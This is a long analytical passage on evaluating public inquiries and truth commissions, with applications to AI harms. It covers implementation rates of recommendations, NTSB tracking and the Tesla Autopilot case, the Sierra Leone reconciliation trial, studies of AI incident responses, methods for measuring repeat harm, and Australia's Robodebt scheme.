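The Uber crash in Tempe shows why rules and reminders rank so low. Uber already prohibited its operators from using phones while driving, but the car's operator used one anyway.

Safeguards on machine learning models are harder to rank. A line in a system prompt that forbids a chatbot to discuss weapons is more like a notice to staff than a design change, because the model may not follow it every time. Further training of the model has the same weakness. Software outside the model that blocks an action, whatever the model produces, belongs nearer the top of the ranking. An inquiry that recommends "stronger safeguards" without specifying which kind leaves the developer free to choose the cheapest.

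The ranking rests more on engineering experience than on controlled trials, and a strong action can do harm. The one-second braking delay in Uber's software, for example, was a design change, which counts as a strong action. Some problems have no strong solution. The Thirlwall Inquiry has called for training for all hospital staff and board members on what to do if they suspect a colleague of harming patients. Training is a weak action, but physical measures such as locks and cameras cannot make a manager believe a doctor's warning.

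### Accepted, carried out and effective

A government accepts a recommendation by announcing that it agrees, which takes little effort at the time. Carrying it out may take years, and only then can anyone find out whether it reduces harm. Journalists often write as if accepting a recommendation, carrying it out and reducing harm were the same thing.

Governments can take years to carry out recommendations they have accepted. A committee of British MPs asked an expert panel to look at two inquiries into hospital deaths, Mid Staffordshire and Morecambe Bay. Wired-Gov reports that nine or more years after the government accepted the recommendations, the panel was still concerned about delays and rated overall progress as requiring improvement.

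An organisation can carry out a recommendation without achieving its purpose. For example, a chatbot company might introduce an age check by the inquiry's deadline, but half the children who try to get past it might succeed. An evaluator would have to test the check to find this out, and few official responses to inquiries include such tests.

### What the British figures measure

The best-known British figure comes from the Thirlwall Inquiry's review of earlier inquiries. McKee and colleagues, citing a newspaper article, report that it examined 29 inquiries from 1994 onwards and found that responsible bodies had adopted 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations, or about one in five. Thomas (2024), in *Politicians and NHS 'failed' to act on key Savile inquiry*, gives the same totals but counts 30 inquiries, going back to 1967. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *30 Inquiries in 30 years examined* also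 counts 30.

The inquiry's lawyers listed the recommendations in a table and looked for public evidence of what had happened to each (Thirlwall Inquiry, 2024). They coloured an entry green if they found evidence that the responsible body had implemented the recommendation. They left it blank if the government had rejected the recommendation, if they could not find enough evidence, or if the work had begun but was not complete. The count of 302 is therefore a minimum, and governments did not necessarily ignore the other 1,100. Thomas also reports that the health service and government had not implemented any of the recommendations of a key inquiry into Jimmy Savile, a television presenter who abused hospital patients. That claim comes from the same exercise, so work on some of those recommendations may have been in progress.

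In September 2024 the health department and NHS England produced their own version, which the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024) published as evidence. Their version has the opposite bias. The bodies responsible for acting assessed their own progress, and their label "Implemented – Ongoing" counts unfinished work as implemented. In 2001 the inquiry into children's heart surgery in Bristol recommended that hospital managers answer to a regulator, as doctors do. The government replied in 2002 that self-regulation for senior managers was not practicable. By 2024 the department was still exploring options for regulating managers, yet its table marks the recommendation "Superseded", which a reader could take to mean that something better had replaced it. The department and NHS England do warn that their labels are not judgments of how effective the changes were.

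The true rate is probably somewhere between the two versions. Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report* summarises the inquiry's final conclusion that health bodies have not implemented most of the recommendations of the past three decades and that no effective system tracks them. That conclusion carries more weight than the newspaper count because by then the inquiry had the government's notes as well as its own lawyers' table.

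There is even less evidence outside health care. *The future of public inquiries* (Warwick, 2024) cites a count of 2,625 recommendations from British public inquiries between 1990 and 2017. Nobody formally tracked them, so it is hard to establish which were carried out.

### Evidence from truth commissions

Langer (2017), in *Are Truth Commissions Just Hot-Air Balloons?*, tracked what happened to the recommendations of three truth commissions, in Kenya, Sierra Leone and Timor-Leste. He read their reports and the research on them, and interviewed 18 commissioners, staff, campaigners and academics. To separate a commission's influence from that of other events after a conflict, he checked whether governments and parliaments mentioned the commission when they acted.

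The governments of Kenya, Timor-Leste and Sierra Leone rarely carried out the recommendations of their truth commissions. Kenya's commission made 91 recommendations, and parliament never debated its report. In 2015 the president apologised for past abuses and announced a fund for victims worth about $100 million. Both resembled measures the commission had asked for, but he did not connect them to the commission, and by November 2016 the fund did not exist. Timor-Leste's commission made 204 recommendations and had a permanent secretariat to follow them up, but parliament indefinitely postponed a law on reparations. Sierra Leone passed an anti-corruption law and some other reforms, usually without citing the commission. Langer concludes that the three commissions had minimal impact on peace, democracy and institutions.

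Varney, who worked for Sierra Leone's commission, is much more positive about it. He describes how civil society groups campaigned for its recommendations on women, children and corruption. The opposition party put some of them in its manifesto, won the next election and carried them out. The results included laws on women's and children's rights and an anti-corruption agency that could bring its own prosecutions.

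Varney has a personal interest in the commission's reputation, but his account shows a weakness in Langer's test. A party may pick up a report's idea from campaigners and never mention the report in parliament. The test can also overstate a commission's influence, because a minister can cite a commission to justify something already planned. A manifesto written between the report and the law is better evidence than the presence or absence of a citation.

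Counting recommendations also leaves out what the process itself does for people. The two-volume project *Beyond Words* studies the recommendations of 13 Latin American commissions. Its closing chapter, *Conclusion* (2022), describes other ways a commission might have an effect, such as commissioners recognising a victim's pain simply by listening. An inquiry may do this well even if none of its recommendations are carried out.

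### Why some lessons last

Some kinds of recommendation seem to work better than others. In the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), the researcher Nathan Critch thought that inquiries are good at improving existing practices but less good at changing the values behind them. Alastair Stark, who has compared inquiries held after crises in several countries with British-style parliaments, agreed that most of the learning consists of small practical measures. He thinks these measures make countries better at handling the next crisis, contrary to the popular view.

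He attributes repeated disasters to institutional amnesia, meaning that governments learn and then forget. Ministers and officials move on, priorities change, and within ten years, or even two, the improvements may have lapsed. Many other recommendations fail without anyone deciding to reject them, because busy departments never get round to them. Deadlines help with this neglect, but only regular checks after a recommendation has been carried out can reveal that an improvement has since lapsed.

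Stark's optimism may not extend to all AI harms. He notes that governments are more comfortable responding to disasters for which nobody blames them, such as floods and earthquakes. They would be much less comfortable responding to harm from an automated system that a ministry had bought and defended.

AI companies may forget even faster than governments. A fault that a developer fixed in one model can return in the next, built by a team that has never heard of the inquiry. An inquiry could guard against this by recommending that the developer turn the conversations that led to the harm into automatic checks and run them on every new version before release. These checks would work even if nobody remembered the inquiry, though they would not catch new kinds of failure.

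### Ways of following up

Special follow-up committees have a poor record. The laws that set up the commissions in Sierra Leone, Liberia and Kenya all required some body to monitor or carry out the recommendations. Varney calls such requirements impractical. He quotes a United Nations expert who found these bodies "feeble" when ministries resisted, because the bodies had no authority over the ministries. He would give the job to an existing institution with its own powers, such as a human rights commission, and have campaign groups publish scorecards.

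Public trackers are a cheaper way to monitor recommendations. The British government set one up after the Grenfell Tower inquiry recommended it, and by November 2025 it had links to recommendations from four inquiries. In March 2026 the Cabinet Office added a dashboard for the inquiry into a man who abused bodies in hospital mortuaries (*Fuller Inquiry*, 2026), which it updated in June and October. A tracker lets anyone see what a department claims to have done, but it relies on the government's own account.

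An inquiry can also do some of the follow-up on its recommendations itself. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry expects each institution to publish its plans within six months and writes to those that do not, according to its *Inquiry Recommendations*. Weightmans, a law firm, notes that a chair can also call people back to explain what they have done, but only until the inquiry ends. Sir Brian Langstaff kept the Infected Blood Inquiry open after its main report in May 2024, so he could hold new hearings a year later and publish a further report in July 2025, which criticised the compensation scheme. Ministers accepted several of his proposals that month. This was quick, but his terms of reference contained an unusual phrase and he had the support of a large, organised group of victims.

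Parliament could take over monitoring recommendations once an inquiry closes, but Warwick notes that only six of 68 British inquiries since 1990 received a full follow-up from a select committee. The House of Lords committee proposed a new parliamentary committee for this purpose, according to the International Bar Association's *UK parliament report stresses need to implement public inquiry recommendations*. The Thirlwall Inquiry has also called for independent monitoring, according to Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report*.

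Stark favours implementation monitors, temporary independent offices that Australian governments have sometimes created to report to parliament every few months. He told the Lords that recommendations had a 100% success rate where governments used one. That figure is encouraging but probably overstates what monitors achieve, because a government that appoints one has usually decided to act already. Monitors also help agencies adapt recommendations to make them workable, and an adapted recommendation may be easier to complete because it requires less.

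The most informative system belongs to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which assigns a public status to each of its recommendations. The main ones are:

| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
| Open – Await Response | The recipient has not yet replied |
| Open – Acceptable Response | The recipient's plan would solve the problem if completed |
| Open – Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees, or its plan falls short |
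| Closed – Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the board asked |
| Closed – Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient solved the problem in another way |
| Closed – Unacceptable Action | The recipient did not solve the problem, and the board has stopped pursuing it |
| Closed – Reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the board that the recommendation was unnecessary or mistaken |

The codes can record a company's failure to act but cannot force it to act, as the case of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, shows. In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a truck crossing the road. In 2017 the board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for, and to develop better ways of checking that drivers were paying attention. The first is a strong action in the patient-safety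 sense. The other five companies replied, but Tesla had not done so by February 2020, when the board reported on another fatal Autopilot crash, in California, and classed the company's response as unacceptable. In October 2021 the board's chair was still asking Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, to act.

The board cannot force a carmaker to act, but the federal road safety regulator can order recalls. In December 2023, after a long investigation by the regulator, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls through a software update. The following April, the regulator began to investigate whether the update had worked. The regulator's powers probably explain the recall better than the board's codes do. Still, the codes showed for years that Tesla had not responded, while a simple list of unfinished recommendations would not have distinguished Tesla from a company that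 was cooperating slowly.

### Why a simple rate misleads

The implementation rate gives weak recommendations, such as training, the same weight as strong ones, such as redesigning a system. An inquiry that makes 16 weak recommendations and 4 strong ones has a rate of 80% if the government carries out only the weak ones. An inquiry that makes 4 of each has a lower rate, 50%, if the government carries out only the strong ones.

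A weighted rate corrects for this:

*R* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of recommendation *i*, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the responsible body has carried it out and 0 if it has not. The table gives weak recommendations a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3.

| | Inquiry A | Inquiry B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak recommendations carried out | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
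| Strong recommendations carried out | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Simple rate | 16/20 = 80% | 4/8 = 50% |
| Weighted rate | 16/28 = 57% | 12/16 = 75% |

Which inquiry ranks higher depends on how much more a strong recommendation, such as a design change, counts than a weak one, such as a training course. If it counts twice as much, both inquiries score 67%. Inquiry A scores higher with a lower weight, and Inquiry B with a higher one. Nobody can prove that any one weight is correct, so an evaluator should publish the raw counts for each level and show how the result changes with different weights.

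Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide what scores highest. A government would be tempted to give low weights to recommendations it had refused, and an inquiry to those that had failed. It would be safer for a small independent group, including at least one member who understands the technology and one who speaks for the people harmed, to set the weights before the government responds. If the inquiry has ranked its own recommendations by urgency, as Sierra Leone's commission did, the group can use that ranking as a starting point. But an urgent recommendation can still be weak, for example if it only asks for a warning label.

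Refusals are harder to score because the recommendation itself may be mistaken. A chair with a legal background, for example, may recommend something that engineers know will not work. Other recommendations may do harm. If a chatbot company kept every conversation for ten years, it would help future investigators but put users' privacy at serious risk. A company that rejects such a proposal and explains why should get a better mark than one that never replies.

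A refusal can also look less justified a few years later. After the first report on the Grenfell fire, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, accepted in principle all its recommendations for central government, including one for personal evacuation plans for residents of tall buildings who could not escape without help. The Home Office later decided that these plans were impractical, and campaigners argued in court that it had to keep the earlier promise, as 5 Essex Chambers' *Public Inquiries and their Recommendations* describes. Regulations made in 2025 then required a version of the plans in England. The Home Office's objections may have been sincere, but some version of the plans was evidently possible.

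The safety board's "Reconsidered" status suggests a fair rule. A recipient that refuses a recommendation should have to publish its reasons, and someone else should judge them. If the reasons are good, the evaluator can leave the recommendation out of the rate. The evaluator should state how many have been left out, because the effect can be large. If reviewers decided that all four of Inquiry B's weak recommendations were mistaken, its simple rate would rise from 50% to 100%, even though no more recommendations had been carried out.

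## Effects on society: redress, trust, law and repeat harm

If a government carries out all of an inquiry's recommendations and harm falls over the next five years, the inquiry may not be the cause. Inquiries follow scandals, which also bring lawsuits, press coverage and angry voters, and any of these could have led to the same compensation or the same law. The Institute for Government's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025) notes that the recent British inquiries into the Post Office and infected blood scandals came after several failed investigations and long campaigns by victims. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries*, a review of 57 studies by Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues (2025), observes that by the time an inquiry ends, others may have dealt with many of the problems, or everyone may have forgotten them.

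Sweeping claims about the value of inquiries are hard to support. The Nuffield Foundation's *New report urges overhaul of UK public inquiries system* describes a report the foundation commissioned, which concludes that British inquiries cost significantly more than their benefits merit. That may be right, but quantifying the benefits requires estimating what would have happened without the inquiries.

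### Separating an inquiry from the scandal behind it

One way to make that estimate is to find similar events that had no inquiry. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007), in *Scything the grass*, used such a comparison group to test the common accusation that British ministers appoint inquiries to make the press lose interest. He took 18 events from 1984 to 2003 that led to a public inquiry and 22 for which people had demanded one in the national press without success, and counted newspaper articles about each event for eight weeks.

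Coverage fell faster after events that had an inquiry, which seemed to support the accusation, but those events had started with much more coverage, and heavy coverage drops steeply whatever the government does. When he chose comparison events that had also attracted heavy coverage, the difference was no longer statistically significant. With only 40 events he could have missed a modest effect, and the match was imperfect, since the events with inquiries still started at 56 articles per newspaper per week against 36 for the others. It would be easy to misjudge an AI inquiry by ignoring the starting level, because complaints about a chatbot probably peak in the week of a scandal and would fall afterwards even if the inquiry did nothing.

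Process tracing suits a single case with no good comparison. The evaluator writes down each link in the claimed chain from inquiry to result, then looks for evidence that should exist only if that link is real. Bakiner's routes of impact can suggest which chains to test. Goodwin and colleagues, for example, credit the inquiry into Harold Shipman, a British family doctor convicted of murdering 15 patients, with changes to the rules on cremation, on doctors' access to drugs and on checking that doctors are still fit to practise. But the murders alone might have produced these changes. An evaluator would check whether officials had drafted the new rules before the inquiry reported, which would count heavily against the inquiry as the cause. The evaluator would also check whether the rules dealt with obscure weaknesses that only the inquiry had uncovered, which would be strong evidence that it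 led to the changes.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how likely it would be under each explanation. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that an inquiry caused an agency to change its software. The evaluator expects a 60% chance of finding an internal memo that cites the inquiry if the inquiry caused the change, and a 10% chance if it did not. Finding the memo raises the probability that the inquiry was the cause to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. Failing to find it lowers the probability to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or 31%, which is still too high to rule the inquiry out. The initial percentages are guesses, so the evaluator should write them down before searching the files.

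Evaluators can use contribution analysis when a result has several causes. They set out how the inquiry was supposed to make a difference, collect evidence for each step, examine the other plausible causes just as closely and revise the account where it is weak. For British postmasters, a fair conclusion might be that the group lawsuit made compensation hard to refuse, the television drama made it urgent and the inquiry's hearings improved the terms. The method does not measure how much credit each deserves. It is also open to abuse, because an evaluator who favours the inquiry can nearly always find some contribution.

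### A randomised trial in Sierra Leone

Random assignment deals with the causal problem best, since chance alone decides who gets the treatment. Nobody can assign national inquiries at random, but researchers have done it with village truth-telling ceremonies in Sierra Leone, which had a civil war from 1991 to 2002. The country's national truth commission had reached few people in the countryside, and a local charity called Fambul Tok ("family talk" in Krio) started work in 2007 to fill that gap.

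In the trial reported in *Can the Wounds of War be Healed?* (Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi, 2015), the charity Fambul Tok identified clusters of up to ten neighbouring villages willing to take part. The researchers paired similar clusters and randomly picked one of each pair for the programme. There the charity spent months on preparation, including training local leaders in mediation, and then held a bonfire ceremony at which victims described what had happened to them and perpetrators asked for forgiveness. Participants faced no punishment and received no money, and each ceremony cost only $150 to $200.

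The trial covered 100 clusters, half of which received the programme, and the researchers surveyed 2,383 people in 200 villages. The main results come from *Community Reconciliation in Sierra Leone*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

| Measure | Villages with the programme, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Trust in former fighters | 22% higher |
| Strength of social networks | 11% higher |
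| Membership of parent-teacher associations | 32% higher |
| Signs of post-traumatic stress disorder | 11% of people, against 8% |
| Depression | 47% more common |
| Anxiety | 37% more common |

People in the villages with the programme were also more forgiving of perpetrators. Their trust in the community in general did not change significantly. Both the good and bad effects lasted nearly three years, although the survey that late covered only the first 40 clusters. The final version of the study, *Reconciling after civil conflict increases social capital but decreases individual well-being*, appeared in *Science* in 2016.

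This is stronger causal evidence than anything available on public inquiries, but the villages had all volunteered, so the results may not apply to places that would have refused. Fambul Tok also set up communal farms and women's groups, which could have strengthened social ties without any truth-telling, though Cilliers and colleagues argue that most of the effects came from the reconciliation itself. The Ebola epidemic interrupted a third round of the trial.

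The researchers offer a plausible reason for the psychological harm. Psychologists have found that a single session of talking through a trauma does not help patients with post-traumatic stress and can make them worse, perhaps because they relive the event without enough time to get used to the memory. A witness at an inquiry may likewise tell their story once, under pressure, and go home. Counselling over several months might prevent the harm, but the trial did not test this. An evaluator should measure the effects on witnesses separately from those on the wider public, because an average could hide harm to the few people whose testimony benefits everyone else.

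### What an inquiry does to public opinion

Governments often hope that an inquiry will restore public confidence. Critics suspect that ministers also use inquiries to protect themselves, first by looking concerned and later by using a judge's authority to make a favourable report more credible. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) tested both suspicions in July 2004 with 474 British adults, who read an invented news story about a health department that had approved a dangerous arthritis drug.

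In one experiment, half the readers learned that the health minister had appointed a public inquiry led by a senior judge. This information made no measurable difference to how responsible they thought the minister was.

In another experiment, participants read a verdict on the affair that either cleared the department or criticised it. Some were told that the verdict came from a judge's inquiry, and others that the same words came from a politician's speech. They then rated how biased it was, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan converted these ratings into a credibility score out of ten.

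| Source of the verdict | Clears the department | Criticises the department |
|---|---|---|
| Politician's speech | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Inquiry report | 4.1 | 6.2 |

An inquiry was therefore more credible than a politician only when it criticised the government, which he calls "conditional credibility". Critical verdicts led readers to hold the health authorities more responsible, but a judge's criticism had no significantly greater effect than a politician's.

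The experiment used a single story, and readers thought the critical verdict was more accurate. The pattern might have reversed with a story in which the department looked innocent. The two verdicts may also have been too alike to reveal any extra influence that judges have. When readers rated how positive or negative the verdict they read was, the two groups' averages were less than one point apart on a ten-point scale. The readers came from an online panel that was not representative of the public, although adjusting for sex and voting intention did not change the main results.

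Sulitzeanu-Kenan sees the same pattern in the 2003 Hutton Inquiry into the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert. Commentators praised Lord Hutton's independence during the hearings, then ridiculed him once his report largely cleared the government. That fits the theory, but some critics objected that he had read his terms of reference too narrowly, which is a reasonable complaint about any inquiry.

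If the finding holds more generally, public trust is a poor measure of an inquiry's quality. An inquiry might correctly conclude that a chatbot played little part in a death, and many people would think it biased for that reason. A better test would be to ask people whether they trust the inquiry before they know its findings, then ask the same people again after the report. It would also help to ask which conclusion they had expected.

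### Why studies of many countries disagree

Political scientists have tried to measure the effects of truth commissions by comparing many countries. *Does Transitional Justice Work?* (Olsen, Payne and Reiter, 2009) examined 91 transitions from authoritarian rule between 1970 and 2004. The researchers recorded whether each country held trials, granted amnesties or set up a truth commission, and compared this with later ratings of its democracy and human rights. Countries that used a truth commission alone did worse. Those that combined trials with amnesties did better, with or without a commission. Trials or amnesties alone had no significant effect.

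Case studies of truth commissions have been more favorable, providing some evidence that commissions can help human rights and, in some circumstances, democracy. But researchers have mostly chosen famous cases, as Brahm complained.

*Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019), a later analysis by a team that included Olsen, Payne and Reiter, reached a different result on trials and amnesties. It found that prosecutions were associated with less torture, killing and political imprisonment, and amnesties with better civil and political rights. Its main findings do not concern truth commissions, but it explains why studies in this field contradict each other.

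The most serious reason is selection. A new government that fears its predecessor's army may set up a truth commission because it does not dare to hold trials, and its country was likely to have a harder time anyway. The invented figures below show how misleading this can be. They assume that a commission has no effect, and that 80% of countries improve if the old army is weak but only 40% if it is strong.

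| | Weak old army | Strong old army | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a commission | 4 of 5 improve | 8 of 20 improve | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Without one | 16 of 20 improve | 2 of 5 improve | 18 of 25 (72%) |

Commissions look harmful in the last column only because most of them were in countries with strong armies. Researchers can adjust for army strength only if they can measure it. Olsen and colleagues took steps to correct for selection, but they could not have adjusted for any factor that nobody recorded.

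Findings also depend on which outcome a study measures. A policy might reduce torture without making elections fairer, so two researchers who both say they measure "democracy and human rights" may get different answers. The data are also crude, because most studies record only whether a country held trials. This puts Argentina, where hundreds of officials faced prosecution, in the same category as South Korea, where only a handful did.

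Researchers don't agree on which bodies were truth commissions. *What is a Truth Commission and Why Does it Matter?* counts more than 70 possible cases and attributes much of the inconsistency in findings to the lack of an agreed list. With so few cases, adding or dropping five could change a study's result.

All these problems will be worse for AI. The harms most likely to lead to an inquiry are the deadliest and most public, and these would probably have produced lawsuits and new laws even without one. Far too few inquiries have finished for statistical analysis, so for some years evaluators will need to rely on process tracing and on small, carefully matched comparisons.

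### What usually follows an AI harm

An evaluator can roughly estimate what would happen without an inquiry by looking at what normally happens after AI causes harm. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 incidents from a public repository that volunteers compile, mostly from news reports. They identified ten kinds of response by reading 200 incidents closely, then used a language model to look for each kind in the whole collection.

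| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
| Lawsuit or other legal action | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
| Fine, dismissal or other penalty | 11% |
| Design change | 11% |
| Public outcry | 9% |
| Change of law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 4% |

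Most responses were early and largely symbolic. Statements, which included denials as well as apologies, were about eight times as common as compensation. Xiao and colleagues also sorted the responses by purpose and found that 15% of incidents led to some remedy and 28% to some reform. The reform figure is generous because it appears to include cases in which a company only took down harmful content.

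The counts of rare responses are the least certain. The model's classification of response types matched human judgments 87% of the time. If it wrongly recorded compensation in 3% of the incidents that had none, about 30 of the 65 recorded cases would be false. But the true figure could also be higher, because private settlements rarely reach the news and lawsuits were often unfinished when the researchers collected the data.

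The study also cannot show whether investigations lead to redress. It counts journalists' reports and companies' internal reviews as investigations, along with official inquiries. Even if the investigated incidents led to compensation more often, the reason could be that serious harms are more likely to lead to both investigation and compensation.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) used a stricter definition of a response and found far fewer. It examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors have tagged responses since 2023. Only 48 had a tagged response, and only five of the tagged reports were official statements that a developer or operator had volunteered. Most of the rest were quotations given to journalists or reactions from other people. In one of the five, a company published a report after its security robot ran into a toddler at a shopping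 centre. The paper notes that even in these official statements, companies promised to learn but did not say what they had learned.

They also found that having an obvious culprit did not bring more accountability. The same known organisation had built and run the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Neither the developer nor the operator was known in 9% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. The victims had nobody to sue, so parents, schools and legislators reacted instead. With only 48 incidents, these differences are suggestive at best.

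Deepfakes have also led to one of the clearest legal changes. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes how survivors and campaign groups pressed for the US Take It Down Act, a federal law against intimate deepfakes, after cases that included fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school. Campaigners achieved this without a national inquiry, so an evaluator should not assume that reform requires one.

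Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of those who built or ran an AI or automated system. They identified six ways organisations resisted these demands. The last column below adds a check that an evaluator could make after an inquiry reports.

| Form of resistance | Example | What to check after an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity | Whether the organisation has said who will put things right |
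| Denying or playing down the harm | An executive of a US eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot | Whether it accepts the inquiry's count of people harmed |
| Limiting who can complain, and where | Clearview AI, based in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it | Whether people who took no part in the inquiry can claim |
| Defending the system | Britain's prime minister called the algorithm that set school exam grades in 2020 "robust" | Whether anyone independent has tested the claimed benefits |
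| Keeping the system secret | Idaho said its formula for setting disability care budgets was a trade secret | Whether outsiders can examine the repaired system |
| Conceding little, or late | Arkansas made exceptions for individual claimants but resisted changing its home-care algorithm | Whether the change covers everyone, and from what date |

Resistance often failed but delayed redress for years. In Idaho, the claimants won a replacement for the formula in 2017, but the state had still not fully introduced it by 2026. By contrast, the British government, which could use teachers' grades instead, abandoned the exam algorithm within days. Disputes tended to end quickly if the harm was easy to see, it was clear who had caused it and a cheap alternative existed. An inquiry can document the harm and trace responsibility, but it has less influence over whether a cheap alternative exists.

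Redress and reform also came separately. Character.AI restricted teenagers' access to its chatbots before the courts had resolved any of the families' lawsuits, and Arkansas repaid benefits but kept the algorithm. A single score for "results" would hide the difference, so an evaluator should record what individuals received, what happened to the system and what happened to the law. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented cases to illustrate a wide range of tactics, so their study cannot show how common each tactic is.

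### Measuring repeat harm

Most inquiries aim to prevent a repeat, but comparing the number of incidents recorded before and after an inquiry can mislead if more people use the system or report what goes wrong. Richards and colleagues warn that incident databases usually reflect reporting habits more than the true number of incidents. An inquiry can itself increase reporting, because people learn from it how to recognise the harm and where to complain. A new legal duty to report would also increase reporting.

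The evaluator therefore needs to estimate a rate:

*r* = *n* / (*s* × *u*)

Here *n* is the number of reported incidents in a year, *s* is the share of all incidents that somebody reports, and *u* is the number of users in millions. The result, *r*, is the estimated number of incidents per million users. Suppose an inquiry examines a chatbot, and these are the figures for the year before it began and a year after its report:

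| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 60 |
| Share of incidents reported | 25% | 50% |
| Estimated incidents | 40 / 0.25 = 160 | 60 / 0.50 = 120 |
| Users | 10 million | 30 million |
| Estimated incidents per million users | 160 / 10 = 16 | 120 / 30 = 4 |

Reports have risen by half, but the estimated risk to each user has fallen by three-quarters. The total number of harms has fallen much less, from 160 to 120, because there are three times as many users. An evaluator should report both the rate, which better shows whether the product has become safer, and the total, which better shows how much harm it does.

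Each of these inputs is uncertain. Small counts vary by chance, which gives the fall in this example a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 83%. The share of incidents reported is a much larger source of uncertainty, because estimating it requires knowing how many incidents went unreported. If the true share was between 15% and 35% before the inquiry and between 30% and 70% afterwards, the fall could be anywhere from 42% to 89%, before allowing for chance. The rate has still fallen unless the reporting share dropped by half or more, which is unlikely after a well-publicised inquiry. If the number of users had stayed at 10 million, the conclusion would be much weaker, because the rate would have fallen only if the reporting share had risen by more than half.

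An evaluator can estimate what share of incidents get reported by comparing the reports with a second, independent list. Suppose people report 60 incidents to a regulator, and hospitals find 30 in their own records, 15 of which are also among the 60. The regulator seems to be hearing about half of all incidents, which implies a total of about 120. This works only if appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. In practice, a death is more likely than a minor injury to appear on both, so the method tends to overestimate the share reported and underestimate the total number of incidents.

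User numbers can mislead as well. A company may count accounts instead of people, and someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day faces more risk than someone who opens it once a month. Incidents per million conversations would often be a better measure, if the company disclosed how many conversations took place. The definition of an incident must also stay the same, because the rates for two years are not comparable if the regulator starts to include near misses in the second. The evaluator should count deaths separately, since a fall in minor incidents could hide a rise in fatal ones.

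For some harms, a regulator with access to the logs would not need to rely on reports. It could draw a random sample of conversations from each year and have reviewers look for dangerous replies without knowing which year they came from. The results would not depend on who chose to complain. However, this method would miss harm that leaves no trace in a conversation, and finding very rare replies would require an enormous sample.

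Even an accurate incident rate does not show that the inquiry caused the improvement. Suppose the chatbot it examined went from 16 incidents per million users to 4, while a rival it did not examine went from 12 to 6 over the same period. If the first chatbot had also halved its rate, it would have reached 8, so the inquiry might account for the further drop of 4. This assumes that the two products would otherwise have improved at the same pace and that the inquiry did not affect the rival. But the rival's engineers may well have read the report and fixed the same fault, in which case the comparison would understate the inquiry's effect.

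## Two finished inquiries judged by the criteria

Australia and the Netherlands have both held major inquiries into benefits systems that demanded money from people who owed little or nothing. Unlike Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair involved machine learning, but the model only helped choose which claims officials checked. All of the inquiries have reported, so an evaluator can follow each one from its mandate to its effects.

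### How Robodebt created false debts

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt compared the earnings people had declared with an average of their yearly earnings in tax records, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains. If the figures differed, the person had to disprove the difference or face a debt, sometimes for work done as long ago as 2010–11.

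Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13. Under a simplified, invented rule, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

| While she was on the benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$600 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$200 |
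| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | 13 × A$400 = A$5,200 |

She declared everything correctly and owes nothing, but under the scheme she would receive a demand for A$5,200. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. The commission's expert on social security, writing for Austaxpolicy, pointed out that averaging works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

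The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had good reason to know this. Its analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to a summary of the commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

### What the royal commission added

The royal commission deserves no credit for ending Robodebt, cancelling the debts or settling the class action, all of which happened before it began. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, around the time the Federal Court found the practice unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to cancel the debts. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Andrews, 2022) puts the value of that settlement at about A$1.2 billion, with 470,000 debts refunded or cancelled.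 The settlement also included A$112 million, which the court approved in June 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

A parliamentary committee had also investigated, held ten public hearings, and recommended a royal commission. The Labor Party promised one before the 2022 election, won, and set it up that August under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) gives the commission's budget as about A$30 million. The commission's terms of reference covered who designed the scheme and why, how the government handled warnings and complaints, the use of private debt collectors, and the human and economic effects.

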